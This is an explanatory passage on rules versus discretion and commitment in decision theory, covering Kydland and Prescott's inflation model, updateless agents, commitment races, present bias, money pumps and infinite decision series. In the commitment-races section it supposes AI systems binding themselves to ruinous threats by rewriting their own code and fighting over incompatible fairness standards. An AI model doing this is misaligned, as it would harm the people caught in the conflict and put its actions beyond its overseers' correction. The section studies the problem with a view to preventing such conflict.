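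### Rules and discretion in economic policy

A government with no rival can face the same problem. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) consider a government that shares its citizens' goals and understands the economy. They show that if it makes the best decision at each date, given what has already happened, it will generally achieve those goals less well than if it had bound itself to a rule.

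In one of their examples, society would rather have no houses on a flood plain, but once houses are there it would rather build dams than let them flood. People foresee the dams and build the houses. A law against building there, or a binding promise not to protect anyone who does, would prevent this. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004) describes a similar problem with taxes on savings. A government that needs a lot of revenue sets its tax rates after people have saved. By then the tax can't discourage saving, so the government takes everything the savings earn. People expect this and save nothing, so the whole tax burden falls on wages.

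Nobody in these examples is short-sighted or changes their tastes. As Stokey (2003), in *Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, emphasises, the problem arises even in a society of identical households. Its source is visible in a model with two periods. Citizens make decisions $x_1$ and $x_2$, the government makes decisions $g_1$ and $g_2$, and $S$ measures how well society does. Citizens choose $x_1$ in the light of what they expect $g_2$ to be. Write $X_1$ and $X_2$ for the rules by which they choose. The best plan then satisfies

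$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial g_2} + \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial X_2}{\partial g_2} + \frac{\partial X_1}{\partial g_2}\left[\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_1} + \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial X_2}{\partial x_1}\right] = 0.$$

The last term is the effect that expecting the later decision had on what people did earlier. A government that decides afresh in the second period leaves this term out, because $x_1$ has already happened. The traveller at the cash machine does the same when she ignores how her policy affected her chance of a ride.

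Kydland and Prescott call the policy that re-optimises at each date "consistent", and the best plan "inconsistent", because the government would later want to abandon it. Their consistent policymaker resembles the sophisticated agent, who plans only what she will later want to do.

### The inflation example

Kydland and Prescott's best-known application concerns inflation and unemployment. Firms and workers agree on wages before they know what prices will be. If prices then rise faster than they expected, labour becomes cheap and firms hire more people. Write $i$ for inflation, $i^e$ for the inflation people expected, $u$ for unemployment and $u^*$ for its natural rate, which is where it settles when nobody is surprised:

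$$u = u^* - \alpha\,(i - i^e).$$

The number $\alpha$ measures how strongly a surprise reduces unemployment. The policymaker chooses $i$ after people have formed their expectations, and wants to minimise the loss

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(u - k u^*)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\gamma\, i^2.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the weight on inflation, and $k$ is below 1 because the policymaker would like unemployment to be lower than its natural rate. With $i^e$ fixed, the best choice satisfies $\gamma i = \alpha(u - ku^*)$. But people understand the policymaker's problem and forecast correctly, so $i = i^e$ and $u = u^*$. Inflation is therefore

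$$i = \frac{\alpha(1-k)u^*}{\gamma}.$$

Suppose the natural rate is 6 percent, the policymaker's target is 4 percent, $\alpha$ is 1 and $\gamma$ is 1/2. If people expect no inflation, the policymaker chooses inflation of 1.33 percent. If they expect 1.33 percent, she chooses 2.22 percent, and so on upwards. Her choice matches their expectation only when they expect inflation of 4 percent.

| | Inflation | Unemployment | Loss |
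|---|---|---|---|
| People expect zero inflation and are surprised | 1.33 | 4.67 | 0.67 |
| A binding rule of zero inflation | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Re-optimising, with correct expectations | 4 | 6 | 6 |

The re-optimising policymaker gets 4 percent inflation and no reduction in unemployment. If she chose zero inflation for one period, people would still expect 4 percent, so unemployment would rise to 10 percent and her loss to 18. Fischer (1988), in *Rules Versus Discretion in Monetary Policy*, finds the same order of outcomes in a version that uses output instead of unemployment. As he puts it, the policymaker tries for the best of the three outcomes and gets the worst, because re-optimising raises inflation but not output.

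Fischer explains why this changed the debate. Economists who favoured fixed rules had previously faced the objection that a policymaker with discretion could follow any good rule and still be free to change course. Kydland and Prescott showed that this freedom itself does harm when people anticipate how she will use it.

How well the model explains real inflation is less certain. The Royal Swedish Academy says research based on the model influenced reforms that made central banks more independent in New Zealand, Sweden and the United Kingdom, and that these reforms were arguably an important factor in the low inflation that followed. But Fischer points out that central banks in Germany, Japan and Switzerland had kept inflation low with discretionary powers, and that Britain and the United States had deflated after major wars to return to the gold standard. Concern for reputation may partly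 substitute for a binding rule.

### A fixed path and a path revised each period

Re-optimising is harmful in the inflation example because people base their wages on what they expect the policymaker to do. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (Kitagawa and Martinalli, 2026) compares policy with and without this kind of influence on expectations. In its "forward guidance" regime, a central bank announces a path for interest rates, which changes what people expect. In its "contemporaneous" regime, people keep expecting the bank to behave as it did before, so each new interest rate surprises them.

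In the contemporaneous regime, Kitagawa and Martinalli compare a path chosen once at the start with one that the bank revises every quarter as shocks arrive. If the bank knows how the economy works and its losses are quadratic, as in the inflation example, the fixed path equals the revised path's expected value at the start. The revised path differs only by responding to shocks.

This equality generally fails when the bank is still learning how strong its policy is. Suppose it wants to close a gap of 6, and one unit of policy closes either 1 or 3, with equal probability. If it must choose now, it minimises its expected squared error with 2.4 units. If it can find out first, it uses either 6 units or 2, an average of 4, so its choice in advance is not the average of its informed choices. A bank that revises its path may also have a reason to experiment, because what it does today affects how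 much it will know later.

Kitagawa and Martinalli also work out what the Federal Reserve should have done from the beginning of 2006, using only data available at the time. They find that in the contemporaneous regime, the Fed should have set much higher interest rates than it did, which would have required large surprises for several quarters in a row. They note that people are unlikely to stay surprised for that long. Once people anticipate the policy, their expectations matter again and Kydland and Prescott's argument applies.

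### When is a binding rule too rigid?

We can add the value of flexibility to the inflation example. Suppose that after people have set their wages, a shock with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ changes unemployment, and the policymaker sees it before she acts. Under a rule of zero inflation she does nothing, so her expected loss is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1-k)^2u^{*2} + \sigma^2\right].$$

With discretion, she still produces too much inflation on average, but she also offsets part of each shock. Her expected loss is

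$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\left(1+\tfrac{\alpha^2}{\gamma}\right)(1-k)^2u^{*2} + \frac{\sigma^2}{1+\alpha^2/\gamma}\right].$$

Discretion is therefore better than the rule when

$$\sigma^2 > \left(1+\tfrac{\alpha^2}{\gamma}\right)(1-k)^2u^{*2}.$$

With the numbers above, the variance must exceed 12, which means a typical shock of about 3.5 percentage points. Discretion becomes more attractive as shocks grow and less attractive as the policymaker's target moves further from the natural rate.

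She could avoid the choice by committing to a *contingent rule*, which fixes in advance how she will respond to each shock but keeps inflation at zero on average. The Royal Swedish Academy notes that a real rule would probably have to be too simple for that. The economist Kenneth Rogoff proposed a compromise in 1985, which is to hand monetary policy to an independent central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does. The expected losses to society, if this banker gives inflation twice the usual weight, are:

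| Typical shock ($\sigma$) | Zero-inflation rule | Discretion | Rogoff's banker | Contingent rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 6.67 | 3.75 | 2.67 |
| 4 | 10 | 8.67 | 6 | 4.67 |

The banker maximises utility at each decision, but her utility function differs from society's. Appointing her leads to lower inflation than ordinary discretion does, and she still responds to shocks, though more weakly.

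Fischer regards the choice between rules and discretion as a matter of degree, depending on how hard it is to change a policy. A central bank can change interest rates easily, but it is harder for a legislature to change the law, and harder still to change a constitution. He adds that the choice must depend partly on how fully anyone can describe the situations that may arise, since a contingent rule covers only those its author has thought of.

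### Committing before one knows the possibilities

An updateless agent's prior may omit a possibility entirely, rather than give it a low probability, so the agent may lack a rule for that possibility even though it appears to have one for every contingency. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin ask what such an agent should do when it becomes aware of something new.

Their example is a game of Chicken between Alice and a driver who predicts her policy perfectly and moves first. Alice gets 0 if she dares and he swerves, −1 if she swerves after he dares, and −10 if they crash. If her policy is always to dare, a normal predictor foresees this and swerves, but a "crazy" predictor dares anyway. If Alice assigns the crazy type prior probability $p$, always daring is worth $-10p$ to her, and swerving when he dares is worth −1. She should therefore plan to swerve if $p$ is above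 1/10.

Now suppose the crazy type has never occurred to her. She adopts the policy of always daring, but then the predictor unexpectedly dares, which makes her think of the crazy type. A *closed-minded* updateless agent ignores the discovery and dares. An *open-minded* one works out the prior she should have had at the start if she had thought of the crazy type, and follows the policy that is best by that prior. If she decides the two types were equally likely, she swerves.

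She is still not an act-by-act maximiser, because she revises her list of possibilities without conditioning on what she has seen. If she decides that $p$ should have been 0.05, always daring was worth −0.5 and remains the better policy. She then dares and crashes, even though she can be certain that this predictor is crazy, because a normal one would have swerved.

Open-mindedness also has a drawback, which is that others can exploit it. If a normal predictor knows that seeing him dare will lead Alice to think of the crazy type and then swerve, he will dare on purpose. She then gets −1, when a closed-minded agent would have got 0. Macé and colleagues consider an agent that is open-minded except where others could exploit this, but it crashes against a crazy predictor, just as the closed-minded agent does. They show that no agent can always follow the best policy by its revised prior and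 also be safe from this kind of exploitation, and they prefer following the best policy.

The proposal doesn't determine what the revised prior should be. One popular principle, reverse Bayesianism, is to keep the ratios between the probabilities of the old possibilities unchanged. If Alice thought a normal predictor was twice as likely to be young as old, she would still think so after learning that some predictors are crazy. Critics reply that discovering a new possibility can be evidence about the old ones.

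Macé and colleagues suggest that an open-minded agent could have reason to become closed-minded if reconsidering takes a lot of effort, if she expects to acquire beliefs she would not now endorse, or if others would find a closed-minded policy easier to predict and so more convincing as a commitment.

### The race to commit first

If the first player to commit does best, every player has a reason to commit early. Daniel Kokotajlo described this problem in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). Agents that choose purely by consequences will make threats when they expect the victim to give in, and will give in to threats that they believe. Each therefore wants to commit before it learns what the others have committed to. The order depends on what each agent knows rather than on clock time, so an agent can lose the race just by working out what the other will do.

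Suppose two agents are dividing a resource worth 100. Each can commit at once to demanding 60, or wait and accept the best deal that is left. If both commit, they fight and get nothing:

| | Other commits | Other waits |
|---|---|---|
| Commit to 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Wait | 40 | 50 |

If an agent thinks the other will commit with probability $q$, committing is better for it when $60(1-q) > 40q + 50(1-q)$, that is, when $q$ is below 0.2. Two agents who each consider the other only 10 percent likely to commit will both commit and get nothing. Larger demands are even more tempting if the other side would accept any offer rather than fight. For a demand of 90, committing is better whenever $q$ is below 0.8.

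This can happen even when the agents aren't greedy. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullying but define it differently. Suppose A's utility is proportional to its share of the resource, and B's to the square root of its share. The Nash bargaining solution picks the split with the largest product of the two agents' gains in utility, which gives A 66.7 percent of the resource. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each agent the same fraction of the most utility it could have gained, as Gauthier's fair bargain does for two people. It gives A 61.8 percent and B 38.2 percent. If A has committed to the first standard and B to the second, their demands add up to 104.9 percent, and they fight over less than 5 percent of the resource.

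Kokotajlo answers the objection that clever agents would see this coming by arguing that each agent gains by committing sooner, even though they would all benefit from thinking longer first. Another objection is that people rarely carry out ruinous threats. Kokotajlo replies that people find it hard to make lifelong commitments at will, whereas an AI system could bind itself by changing its own code. He recalls a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until she got some candy, and who could have been harmed if she had been able to make the threat binding.

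Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped develop functional decision theory, disputes that updateless agents would be afraid to learn. In a comment on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), he argues that such an agent reacts to news exactly as its earlier self would have wanted, so information cannot harm it unless someone accepts a loss to punish it for knowing. Martín Soto, who wrote the essay, agrees that the agent can safely take in information, but he thinks the difficulty is deciding in advance how much its actions should depend on what it learns about others. If they depend on it a lot, the agent can avoid fights but others can exploit it. The best amount depends on the agent's prior, and agents with different priors may adopt policies that clash.

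A reader of Soto's essay suggested being updateless about observations but not about the results of one's own calculations, so that an agent would never have a reason to stop thinking. Soto answers that this works if everyone does it, but that some agents might still gain by committing before they have thought. He also doubts that greater intelligence alone will solve the problem. As a machine gets better at Go, it beats humans more easily but not a copy of itself, and bargaining with equally clever agents may be more like playing the copy.

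Another reply is to refuse unfair demands only some of the time. If one agent demands 60 out of 100 when the fair share is 50, the other can accept the remaining 40 with a probability slightly below 5/6 and otherwise refuse. The demand then brings in less than 50 on average, so an agent that foresees this policy has no reason to make it, and most disputes still end in a deal. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) raises the difficulty that the agent making the demand may have committed to it earlier, when it expected a softer response.

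In its agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which studies how to prevent conflict between powerful AI systems, proposes *safe Pareto improvements*, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. In one example, each agent keeps its original demands but adds a clause for cases where those demands would lead to a fight. If both agents have the clause, each proposes a better outcome, and they adopt it if the proposals match. The agents do not have to agree beforehand on what is fair. In one version, neither agent ends up worse off than if it had given in to the other's demand, so two agents who each demanded 60 out of 100 would get at least 40 each.

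However, making conflict less damaging can lead agents to demand more. If two agents who both demanded 60 got 40 each, committing would never be worse than waiting, and it would be better if there was any chance that the other would wait. Both would then commit and get 40, although they would have got 50 each if both had waited. The agenda acknowledges this danger and expects agents to accept such a clause only from others whose demands the clause does not inflate. How to define that condition exactly is still an open question.

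## Does choosing case by case do worse over a long series of one's own decisions?

An agent that deals with nobody else has no one to threaten or reassure, so a commitment can benefit it only by changing what it does later. If its utilities are fixed and it updates its beliefs correctly, the plan that was best at the start normally stays best, and choosing case by case does no worse than committing to that plan. But choosing case by case can do much worse if the agent's preferences change over time or are circular, or if the series of decisions never ends.

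### Saving with present bias

Economists often write the utility, at time $t$, of a person with *present bias* as

$$U_t = u(c_t) + \beta \sum_{k=1}^{T-t} \delta^k\, u(c_{t+k}).$$

Here $c_t$ is what she consumes at time $t$, $u$ is the utility of consuming it, and $T$ is the last period. The discount factor $\delta$ applies to each period of delay, and $\beta$, which is below 1, applies once to everything that is not immediate. When she compares next year with the year after, $\beta$ cancels out. When next year arrives, $\beta$ applies only to the later year, so she wants to spend more than she planned.

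Suppose a retired woman has 110,000 dollars to last ten years, with no interest. Let $\beta$ be 1/2 and $\delta$ be 1, and let her utility be the logarithm of what she spends. Her best plan is to spend twice as much this year as in each later year, which means 20,000 now and then 10,000 a year. A year later she has 90,000 left and wants to treat the new present in the same way, so she spends 18,000. If she plans afresh every year, her spending (in thousands) is:

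| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the plan | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Re-optimises | 20 | 18 | 16 | 14 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 |

In the first year, she would give up about 15,600 of her 110,000 dollars to be able to bind herself. Her later selves also lose because she can't. Even in year two, when she overspends by 8,000, she would rather spend 10,000 a year to the end than start at 18,000 and fall to 2,000. But keeping to the plan in year two would not make her keep to it in year three. Her successive selves are much like the two armed neighbours, who would both be better off if both disarmed.

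Foresight alone doesn't help her here, because with logarithmic utility the best share to spend today does not depend on how her later selves will divide the rest. A sophisticated agent therefore spends exactly what a naive one does, as the economist Robert Pollak proved in 1968. *Who saves more, the naive or the sophisticated agent?* (Groneck, Ludwig and Zimper, 2024) extends the comparison to utilities of the form $u(c) = c^{1-\theta}/(1-\theta)$, where a higher $\theta$ means a stronger wish to keep consumption even over time. Logarithmic utility corresponds to $\theta = 1$. When the two agents' savings differ, the sophisticated one saves a larger share of her wealth if $\theta$ is above 1 and a smaller share if it is below 1. This holds for any discount factors, even for people who give too much weight to the future.

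This is because a sophisticated agent knows her later selves will divide the money badly. Each dollar she leaves them does less good, which is a reason to leave less, but they will also be worse off, which is a reason to leave more. The second reason outweighs the first when $\theta$ is high. The effect can be small. Over three periods with $\beta = 1/2$ and $\delta = 1$, if $\theta$ is 2, the naive agent spends 41.4 percent of her wealth in the first period and the sophisticated agent spends 41.1 percent. If $\theta$ is 1/2, the naive agent spends 66.7 percent and the sophisticated agent 69.0 percent. Groneck and colleagues show that the result still holds when investment returns are risky, but does not always hold when future wages are uncertain or the agent can borrow only up to a limit.

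### A plan can be biased too

Foresight makes more difference when the choices are all-or-nothing. In *Commitment*, Collins describes someone who can spend money each month for a utility of 10, or save for three months and buy a jacket worth 45. With $\beta = 1/2$ and $\delta = 1$, saving is worth 22.5 to her at the start and spending is worth 20, so a naive agent begins to save. A month later, spending what she has for 20 now and 10 next month is worth 25 to her, while the jacket is still worth 22.5, so she gives up saving. A sophisticated agent foresees this and never starts. If a shop will reserve the jacket for a fee worth 1, she pays it, because a jacket she is sure to get is worth 21.5 after the fee, which is more than the 20 from spending.

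Two more examples, from Collins, in *Sophisticated present bias*, use the same discount factors. One agent can see a film worth 6 today, one worth 10 next week, or one worth 16 in two weeks. Another must pay a library fine of 10 dollars today, 15 next week or 25 in two weeks. Adding up the utilities without any discounting gives:

| | Naive | Sophisticated | Resolute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacket | 30 | 30 | 45 |
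| Film | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| Fine | −25 | −10 | −15 |

The sophisticated agent sees the worst film because she knows she would not hold out for the best one. Her foresight helps her with the fine, because she knows that if she puts off paying once, she will put it off again.

The resolute agent does best with the jacket and the film, but she pays 5 dollars more than she had to on the fine. When she made her plan, 15 dollars next week seemed like 7.50, so she planned to wait. Keeping to a plan protects her from later bias, but not from the bias she had when she made it. The retired woman's plan has the same flaw, if it is a flaw, because it gives the first year twice as much as any other year.

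### Preferences that run in a circle

Quinn's self-torturer, who is paid to turn up an electric current, has constant but circular preferences. He prefers each setting to the one below it, but he also prefers setting 0 to setting 1,000. If he follows his preference each week, he ends up in agony with ten million dollars. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Quinn's remark that most of us are like the self-torturer in some way, since one more bite of food never makes us look fatter but many bites do.

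Foresight would save the self-torturer from agony, but where he stopped would depend on how high the dial went. Suppose he thinks a rise of fewer than 100 settings is always worth the money and a rise of 100 or more never is. If the dial ends at 1,000, then at 900 he would stop, because he would otherwise end up at 1,000. At 800 he would stop because he would otherwise end up at 900. Reasoning back like this, he refuses to leave 0 and gets no money, although he would prefer to be at 50. If the dial went up to 1,050, the same reasoning would take him to 50. A resolute agent could pick a setting he finds acceptable and stop there.

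A *money pump* is a series of trades that exploits preferences that run in a circle. *Money-Pump Arguments* opens with a professor in 1955 who has been promised a full professorship at 5,000 dollars. He prefers it to an associate professorship at 5,500, and he prefers the associate professorship to an assistant professorship at 6,000. But he prefers the assistant professorship to the full one, because it pays so much more. The dean lets him swap the full professorship for the assistant one, then the assistant one for the associate one, then the associate one for the full one, and takes a bribe of 20 dollars each time. The professor ends up with his original contract and 60 dollars less.

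If he knew what was coming, he would stop after the first swap. Gustafsson therefore describes a pump that works on people with foresight. In terms of the professor's story, the dean first offers to settle the matter for 20 dollars, leaving him with the full professorship. If he declines, the dean will offer him the associate post, and if he declines that too, the assistant post. The professor reasons backwards:

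- At the last offer, he would take the assistant post over the full one.
- At the offer before it, he would therefore take the associate post, which he prefers to the assistant one.
- Declining the first offer would thus leave him with the associate post, and he would rather pay 20 dollars and be a full professor.

So he pays for something he could have kept for nothing.

A resolute professor blocks the pump by sticking to a plan to decline all three offers. Gustafsson accepts that this would save the money, but argues that no way of being resolute successfully defends the professor's preferences. If the professor still prefers the assistant post when he turns it down, he is choosing against everything he cares about then, which Gustafsson considers irrational. If he has changed his preferences to fit the plan, he has given up the ones he was supposed to be defending. As Gustafsson puts it,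 "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments." If the plan makes him unable to accept, he had an extra option at the start that was not part of the problem. The professor might instead care about not being exploited, but Gustafsson replies that at the last offer, any chance he has already lost is a sunk cost, and that it is irrational to care about it for its own sake.

Someone who accepts Gauthier's or McClennen's view of rational plans will reject the first of these replies. But even if resoluteness is rational, the money pump is not an argument against maximising expected utility case by case. An expected-utility maximiser ranks all options on a single scale, so her preferences cannot be cyclic.

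An agent can also go wrong because some options are hard to compare. In an example from the philosopher John Broome, Abraham cannot say whether obeying God or saving his son Isaac is better, and does not find them equally good. He sets out to sacrifice Isaac, then turns back at the foot of the mountain. Each choice seems permissible, yet turning back is worse than never having left, since Isaac no longer trusts him. Abraham could avoid this with a very mild form of commitment, keeping to a plan unless he prefers to abandon it. Gustafsson objects that if Abraham does not prefer the plan, it is hard to see why abandoning it would be irrational. He argues instead that a rational agent has no such gaps in its preferences.

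### Series that never end

An infinite series of choices can lead even an agent with consistent preferences to a terrible outcome. In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) describe a man in Purgatory whom God offers two days in Heaven in exchange for one day in Hell. Each evening, before the man has spent any of his days in Heaven, God repeats the offer. The man always accepts, so he spends eternity in Hell.

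In another of their puzzles, a stranger is about to toss a coin until it lands tails, and offers an endless list of bets on when that will happen. The first bet pays 3 dollars if tails comes on toss 1 and loses 1 dollar if it never comes. The second loses 4 dollars if tails comes on toss 1 and pays 9 if it comes on toss 2. The third loses 10 on toss 2 and pays 21 on toss 3. Every bet has a positive expected value, with the first worth 1.50 dollars on average, the second 25 cents and the third 12.5 cents. But whenever tails comes, the winning bet pays 1 dollar less than the next bet loses, so anyone who takes them all is certain to lose a dollar.

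The man in Purgatory makes the simple mistake of ignoring the offers he will accept later. The *Satan's Apple* case does not involve that mistake. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that he finishes within a couple of minutes. She may eat whatever she takes, but if she takes infinitely many pieces, God will expel her from the Garden. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) gives a version in which the pieces are worth 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and expulsion subtracts 10.

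Suppose Eve is sure that taking or refusing a piece won't affect her other choices. If she takes only finitely many other pieces, one more won't lose her the Garden. If she takes infinitely many, she will lose it anyway and may as well have the extra apple. She therefore takes every piece and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9, when she could have had almost 1.

If Eve could bind herself, she could commit to taking the first million pieces and no more. There is no best number, since one more piece would always be better. Merely planning to stop does not help, because after a million pieces she still has good reason to take the next. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that if she cannot bind herself or influence her later choices, she is rationally required to get herself expelled. They compare her to an infinite team of advisers in separate cubicles, each deciding about one piece. Adviser 37 cannot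 affect what the others do, so he should recommend taking piece 37. On their view, such agents are punished "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind".

Gustafsson disagrees about a related series, in which an exploiter keeps offering a little more money but takes it all back, and more, from anyone who never stops accepting. If rationality required an agent to accept every offer, she would foresee at the first one that accepting leads to a loss, and would refuse. So rationality cannot require her to accept them all. This argument works because refusing ends the series, so it doesn't apply to Eve, who will get the rest of the offers whether or not she refuses this one.

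*Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* uses Eve's case against money-pump arguments in general. People like her can be exploited although nothing is obviously wrong with their preferences. If binding and similar solutions fail, being exploitable does not show that an agent's preferences are irrational.

### Is the inability to bind oneself an excuse?

Meacham states the defence of case-by-case choice as a general principle. If a decision theory has a bad result only for agents who cannot bind themselves, the result doesn't count against the theory. He then shows that accepting this principle would mean disregarding many bad results.

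One of his examples, from Arntzenius, is a series of ten baseball games in which one team has a 90 percent chance of winning each game. A bet on the favourite wins 1 dollar or loses 2, and a bet on the underdog wins 2 or loses 1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor announces whether the gambler will win it. An evidential decision theorist backs the underdog whichever announcement she hears, because a winning bet on the underdog pays more than one on the favourite and a losing bet costs less. Over ten games she can expect to lose 7 dollars, while a causal decision theorist ignores the announcements, backs the favourite and can expect to gain 7. If the evidential decision theorist could bind herself before the first announcement, she would back the favourite every time, so under the principle her losses don't count against her theory.

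The principle would also excuse causal decision theory in a case from the philosopher Reed Richter. A man in the desert must walk to Damascus or Aleppo, and Death is waiting in whichever city he was predicted to choose. Each time he nears a city, he grows more confident that Death is there and turns round. He wastes four hours before approaching nightfall forces him to pick the nearer city. If he could bind himself to one city, he would walk straight there.

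Meacham objects that an agent who can bind herself faces a different decision problem, with extra options. How a theory performs there is irrelevant to how it performs for someone without those options. He grants that a bad result would be excusable if no theory could avoid it without binding. But some theories do avoid it, and he constructs one, which he calls *cohesive decision theory*. Its agent does what she would have wanted to bind herself to do. She considers strategies $S$, each of which assigns an act to every combination of beliefs, utilities and options she might have, and scores them by

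$$CoEU(S) = \sum_w P_0(w : S)\, u_0(w).$$

Here $w$ is a way the world might be, $P_0(w : S)$ is the probability she would initially have given it supposing that she follows $S$, and $u_0(w)$ is its utility by her initial standards. She then does whatever the best strategy prescribes in her present situation. Like the updateless agent, she needs no willpower and no earlier plan, but she does need a starting point, for which Meacham suggests the probabilities she ought to have had with no evidence.

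In Satan's Apple no strategy is best, so Meacham lets Eve use any strategy that comes close enough. Taking the first 100 pieces comes close enough, so she may stop at 100. But so does taking 101, and the theory doesn't require her to stop at any particular piece. A resolute Eve who had planned to stop at 100 would have to stop there.

Meacham himself also points out an awkward result of the theory. An alcoholic enjoys the atmosphere of her local bar but believes that she will probably drink if she goes. The best strategy is to go and not drink, so under the theory she should go, which is risky because she may not follow the rest of the strategy. Under sophisticated choice, she would stay at home. Meacham's objection to the binding defence is sound, since being hard to avoid doesn't make Eve's loss any smaller. But the bar example shows that his alternative is safe only for agents who can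 rely on themselves to follow it.

### Long-run growth is a separate matter

People sometimes think that maximising expected value at every step leads to ruin over a long series of bets, and that a committed agent would avoid it. Suppose a gambler can repeatedly bet any share $f$ of her wealth at even odds, and wins 60 percent of the time. Each round multiplies her expected wealth by $1 + 0.2f$, which is highest when she stakes everything, but then a single loss wipes her out. If she does this every time, her expected wealth after 20 rounds is about 38 times what she started with. She has about a 1 in 27,000 chance of having 1,048,576 times as much, and otherwise has nothing.

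She could instead maximise the long-run growth rate of her wealth, which is

$$g(f) = 0.6\ln(1+f) + 0.4\ln(1-f).$$

This is highest at $f = 0.2$, where it is about 2 percent a round. Gamblers call this rule the Kelly criterion. After 100 rounds, starting from 1 dollar, the results are:

| Share staked | Expected wealth | Wealth with 60 wins and 40 losses |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50.5 | 7.5 |
| 40% | 2,200 | 0.78 |
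| 100% | 83 million | 0 |

The two gamblers' results differ because they have different utility functions, and committing in advance would not change how much either one stakes. The gambler who wants the highest expected wealth would still stake everything every time if she had to fix her stakes for all 100 rounds at the start, because that maximises each factor in the product. The gambler whose utility is the logarithm of her wealth stakes 20 percent in every round, even if she considers each bet separately.

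A binding plan can help the expected-wealth maximiser only if the bets never stop. For any fixed number of rounds, staking everything each time is best by her standard, but if she does it forever, she will lose everything with probability 1. She is then in Eve's position, and would do better if she could commit to stopping after some number of rounds.

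## Do agents that keep commitments do better over many dealings with others?

When an agent deals with other people many times, what she does now can affect how they treat her later. This gives even an agent who maximises utility at each decision a reason to keep her word.

Suppose the same two traders play a prisoner's dilemma every month. If both cooperate, each gets the reward $R = 3$. If both defect, each gets the punishment $P = 1$. If only one defects, the defector gets the temptation payoff $T = 5$ and the other trader gets $S = 0$. The discount factor $\delta$ is the weight of next month's payoff relative to this month's, and it is lower if the traders may not meet again.

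### When retaliation is enough

Suppose each trader cooperates until the other defects, and then defects for ever. Cooperating every month is worth $R + \delta R + \delta^2 R + \dots$, which adds up to $R/(1-\delta)$. A trader who cheats gets $T$ once and $P$ every month after that. Cooperating is at least as good when

$$\frac{R}{1-\delta} \ge T + \frac{\delta P}{1-\delta}, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad \delta \ge \frac{T-R}{T-P}.$$

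With these payoffs the threshold is 2/4 = 0.5. At $\delta = 0.9$, cooperating is worth 30 and cheating 14. At $\delta = 0.3$, cooperating is worth 4.3 and cheating 5.4.

A far-sighted straightforward maximiser therefore cooperates at $\delta = 0.9$, just as a constrained maximiser would. She also retaliates without having committed to it, because defecting is her best reply to a partner who will defect from now on. So repetition alone doesn't give the committed agent an advantage.

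Milder retaliation can also work. *Tit for tat* cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. It won both of the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments for the repeated prisoner's dilemma (Philipps 1994, *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law*). But it returns to cooperating right after the partner does, so a partner can cheat one month and cooperate the next. For the partner to gain nothing by this, $\delta$ must be at least $(T-R)/(R-S)$, which is 2/3 here.

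Breaking a commitment can lose a trader future cooperation even if she never meets the same partner twice. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner et al., 2025) distinguishes direct reciprocity, which needs repeated meetings, from indirect reciprocity, in which observers witness one-off dealings and keep track of reputations. If all her future partners hear about a breach and refuse to cooperate with her, a trader faces the same calculation as when she deals repeatedly with one partner.

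Retaliation makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If each trader expects the other to defect every month, each does best by defecting every month, however patient they are.

### Last rounds, hidden breaches and costly punishments

The two kinds of agent do behave differently if everyone knows which round is the last. *Reputation Effects* (Mailath, 2007) gives the standard argument. Nobody can retaliate after the last round, so both players defect in it. Their behaviour in the second-last round can't affect the last one, so they defect there too, and so on back to the first round. Over ten rounds, two straightforward maximisers get 10 each, while two constrained maximisers who recognise each other get 30 each.

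A little doubt can rescue cooperation between maximisers. As Mailath explains, Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson showed in 1982 that if each player thinks the other might be someone who simply plays tit for tat, two rational players will cooperate in most rounds of a long enough game. A simplified case shows why length matters. Suppose a maximiser thinks that her partner plays tit for tat with probability $p$ and otherwise always defects. She could defect throughout, or she could cooperate until the last round and stop early if her partner defects. Over $n$ rounds without discounting, the second plan gains her $2n-2$ if her partner plays tit for tat and costs her 1 if he doesn't. It is better when

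$$p > \frac{1}{2n-1}.$$

For ten rounds, $p$ must be above 5.3 percent, and for a hundred rounds, 0.5 percent is about enough.

The economist Reinhard Selten's chain-store game shows how such an arrangement ends. A chain has shops in many towns, and in each town in turn a rival decides whether to open. A rival gets 0 if it stays out, 1/2 if it opens and the chain tolerates it, and −1/2 if the chain starts a price war, which also costs the chain more than sharing the market. Suppose rivals think there is one chance in a thousand that this chain always fights. In the equilibrium that Kreps and Wilson found, a rival stays out for certain if $0.001 > (1/2)^n$, where $n$ is the number of towns left, including its own. So rivals stay out until only nine towns remain. This holds whether the chain began with 20 towns or 2,000, because the condition depends only on how many are left. In the last nine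 towns, an ordinary chain sometimes tolerates a rival, while a committed one fights every rival that opens and bears the losses, unless rivals can see that it is committed and so stay out.

Hidden breaches also separate the two agents. If a partner notices a breach only with probability $d$, and never raises a false alarm, the threshold for cooperation between maximisers becomes

$$\delta \ge \frac{T-R}{(T-R) + d\,(R-P)}.$$

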